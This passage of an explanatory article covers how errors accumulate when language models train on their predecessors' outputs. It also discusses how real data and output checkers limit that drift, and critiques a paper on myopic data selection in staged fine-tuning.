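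Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 37 per cent, and if none does, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn about it. The frequencies of common topics drift too. If each generation learns a topic's frequency *p* from *n* documents written by the previous one, the expected value of *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* each time. The average frequency across many chains of models stays the same, but in any single chain the topic eventually appears in every document or in none.

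Systematic errors build up faster. Developers often set a model to favour its more probable outputs, because these tend to be better. If that setting squares the odds between two phrasings, a 60:40 split becomes 69:31 in the first generation, 84:16 in the second and 96:4 in the third. A larger sample wouldn't prevent this shift.

Real data stop these errors from building up. If a share *r* of each generation's training data is real, an error in the first model is multiplied by 1 − *r* each generation. With 10 per cent real data, 12 per cent of the error is left after 20 generations. New sampling errors keep appearing, but the typical error levels off at a little over twice that of a single sample. The rare disease can return, because it still appears in real documents. Hardt notes that fresh real data or an accumulated store of it can stabilise the loop.

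Checking outputs also helps by adding information that the model didn't have. Pu and colleagues found that a model trained on programs it had written improved greatly when a filter ran each program, and failed completely without the filter. But a checker only removes bad outputs, so it can't supply missing ones. If a model always proves theorems by the same method, every proof may be correct while other methods disappear from its training data. A biased checker, such as a reward model that scores long answers higher, adds another selection bias. Developers who can check outputs therefore still have a reason to keep real data.

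### Can useful data hinder later learning?

Developers often train a language model in stages, for example on general instructions, then maths, then code. Choosing the examples that help most in one stage could leave the model less prepared for the next. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call this *myopic selection*. They report that choosing examples with high loss or large gradients gave better results than random selection in the current stage, but led to slower learning and more forgetting later.

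These results can't be used as evidence because the paper doesn't establish where its figures came from. It describes the model only as an "8B-class open LLM", lists "candidate datasets" with alternatives such as "OpenHermes or UltraChat", and refers to an "intended implementation". It also says that one table's results come from "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics", which could mean a simulation of training rather than actual training. The paper never says that the figures are simulated, but it doesn't document a repeatable experiment either.

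The paper also has a mathematical argument, which doesn't depend on the figures. For a small training step, the change in the next task's loss is approximately

−η ⟨*g*, ∇L_next⟩

where *g* is the average gradient of the chosen examples, η is the step size and ∇L_next is the gradient of the next task's loss. Suppose a model improves at maths by moving east and at code by moving north. One batch of maths problems moves it north-east and another moves it south-east, by the same distance. Both improve its maths equally, but the first also improves its code and the second makes it worse. A selection rule that measures only the gain in maths can't tell them apart.

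This proves that short-sighted selection can do harm, but not that it usually does. A random batch might also move the model south-east. Yang and colleagues argue that rules based on loss or gradients repeatedly choose examples that push in similar directions, which would make the effect on later tasks more variable. That is plausible, but confirming it would require real training runs.

Actively chosen data can also cause problems when the model is replaced. Lowell and colleagues (2019), cited by Farquhar and colleagues, observed that such data become tied to the model that chose them, and that datasets often outlast models. If the hospital replaces its classifier in three years, it will still have 500 scans that were informative for the old one. Any scans among them that were picked at random would be useful to any later classifier.

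Yang and colleagues recommend testing selection methods on a later task as well as the current one. Researchers could train some copies of a model on chosen examples and others on random examples, with the same budget, then train all of them on the same next task. They would need to measure how quickly each copy learns and how much it forgets, over enough runs and task orders to separate the effect of selection from chance.
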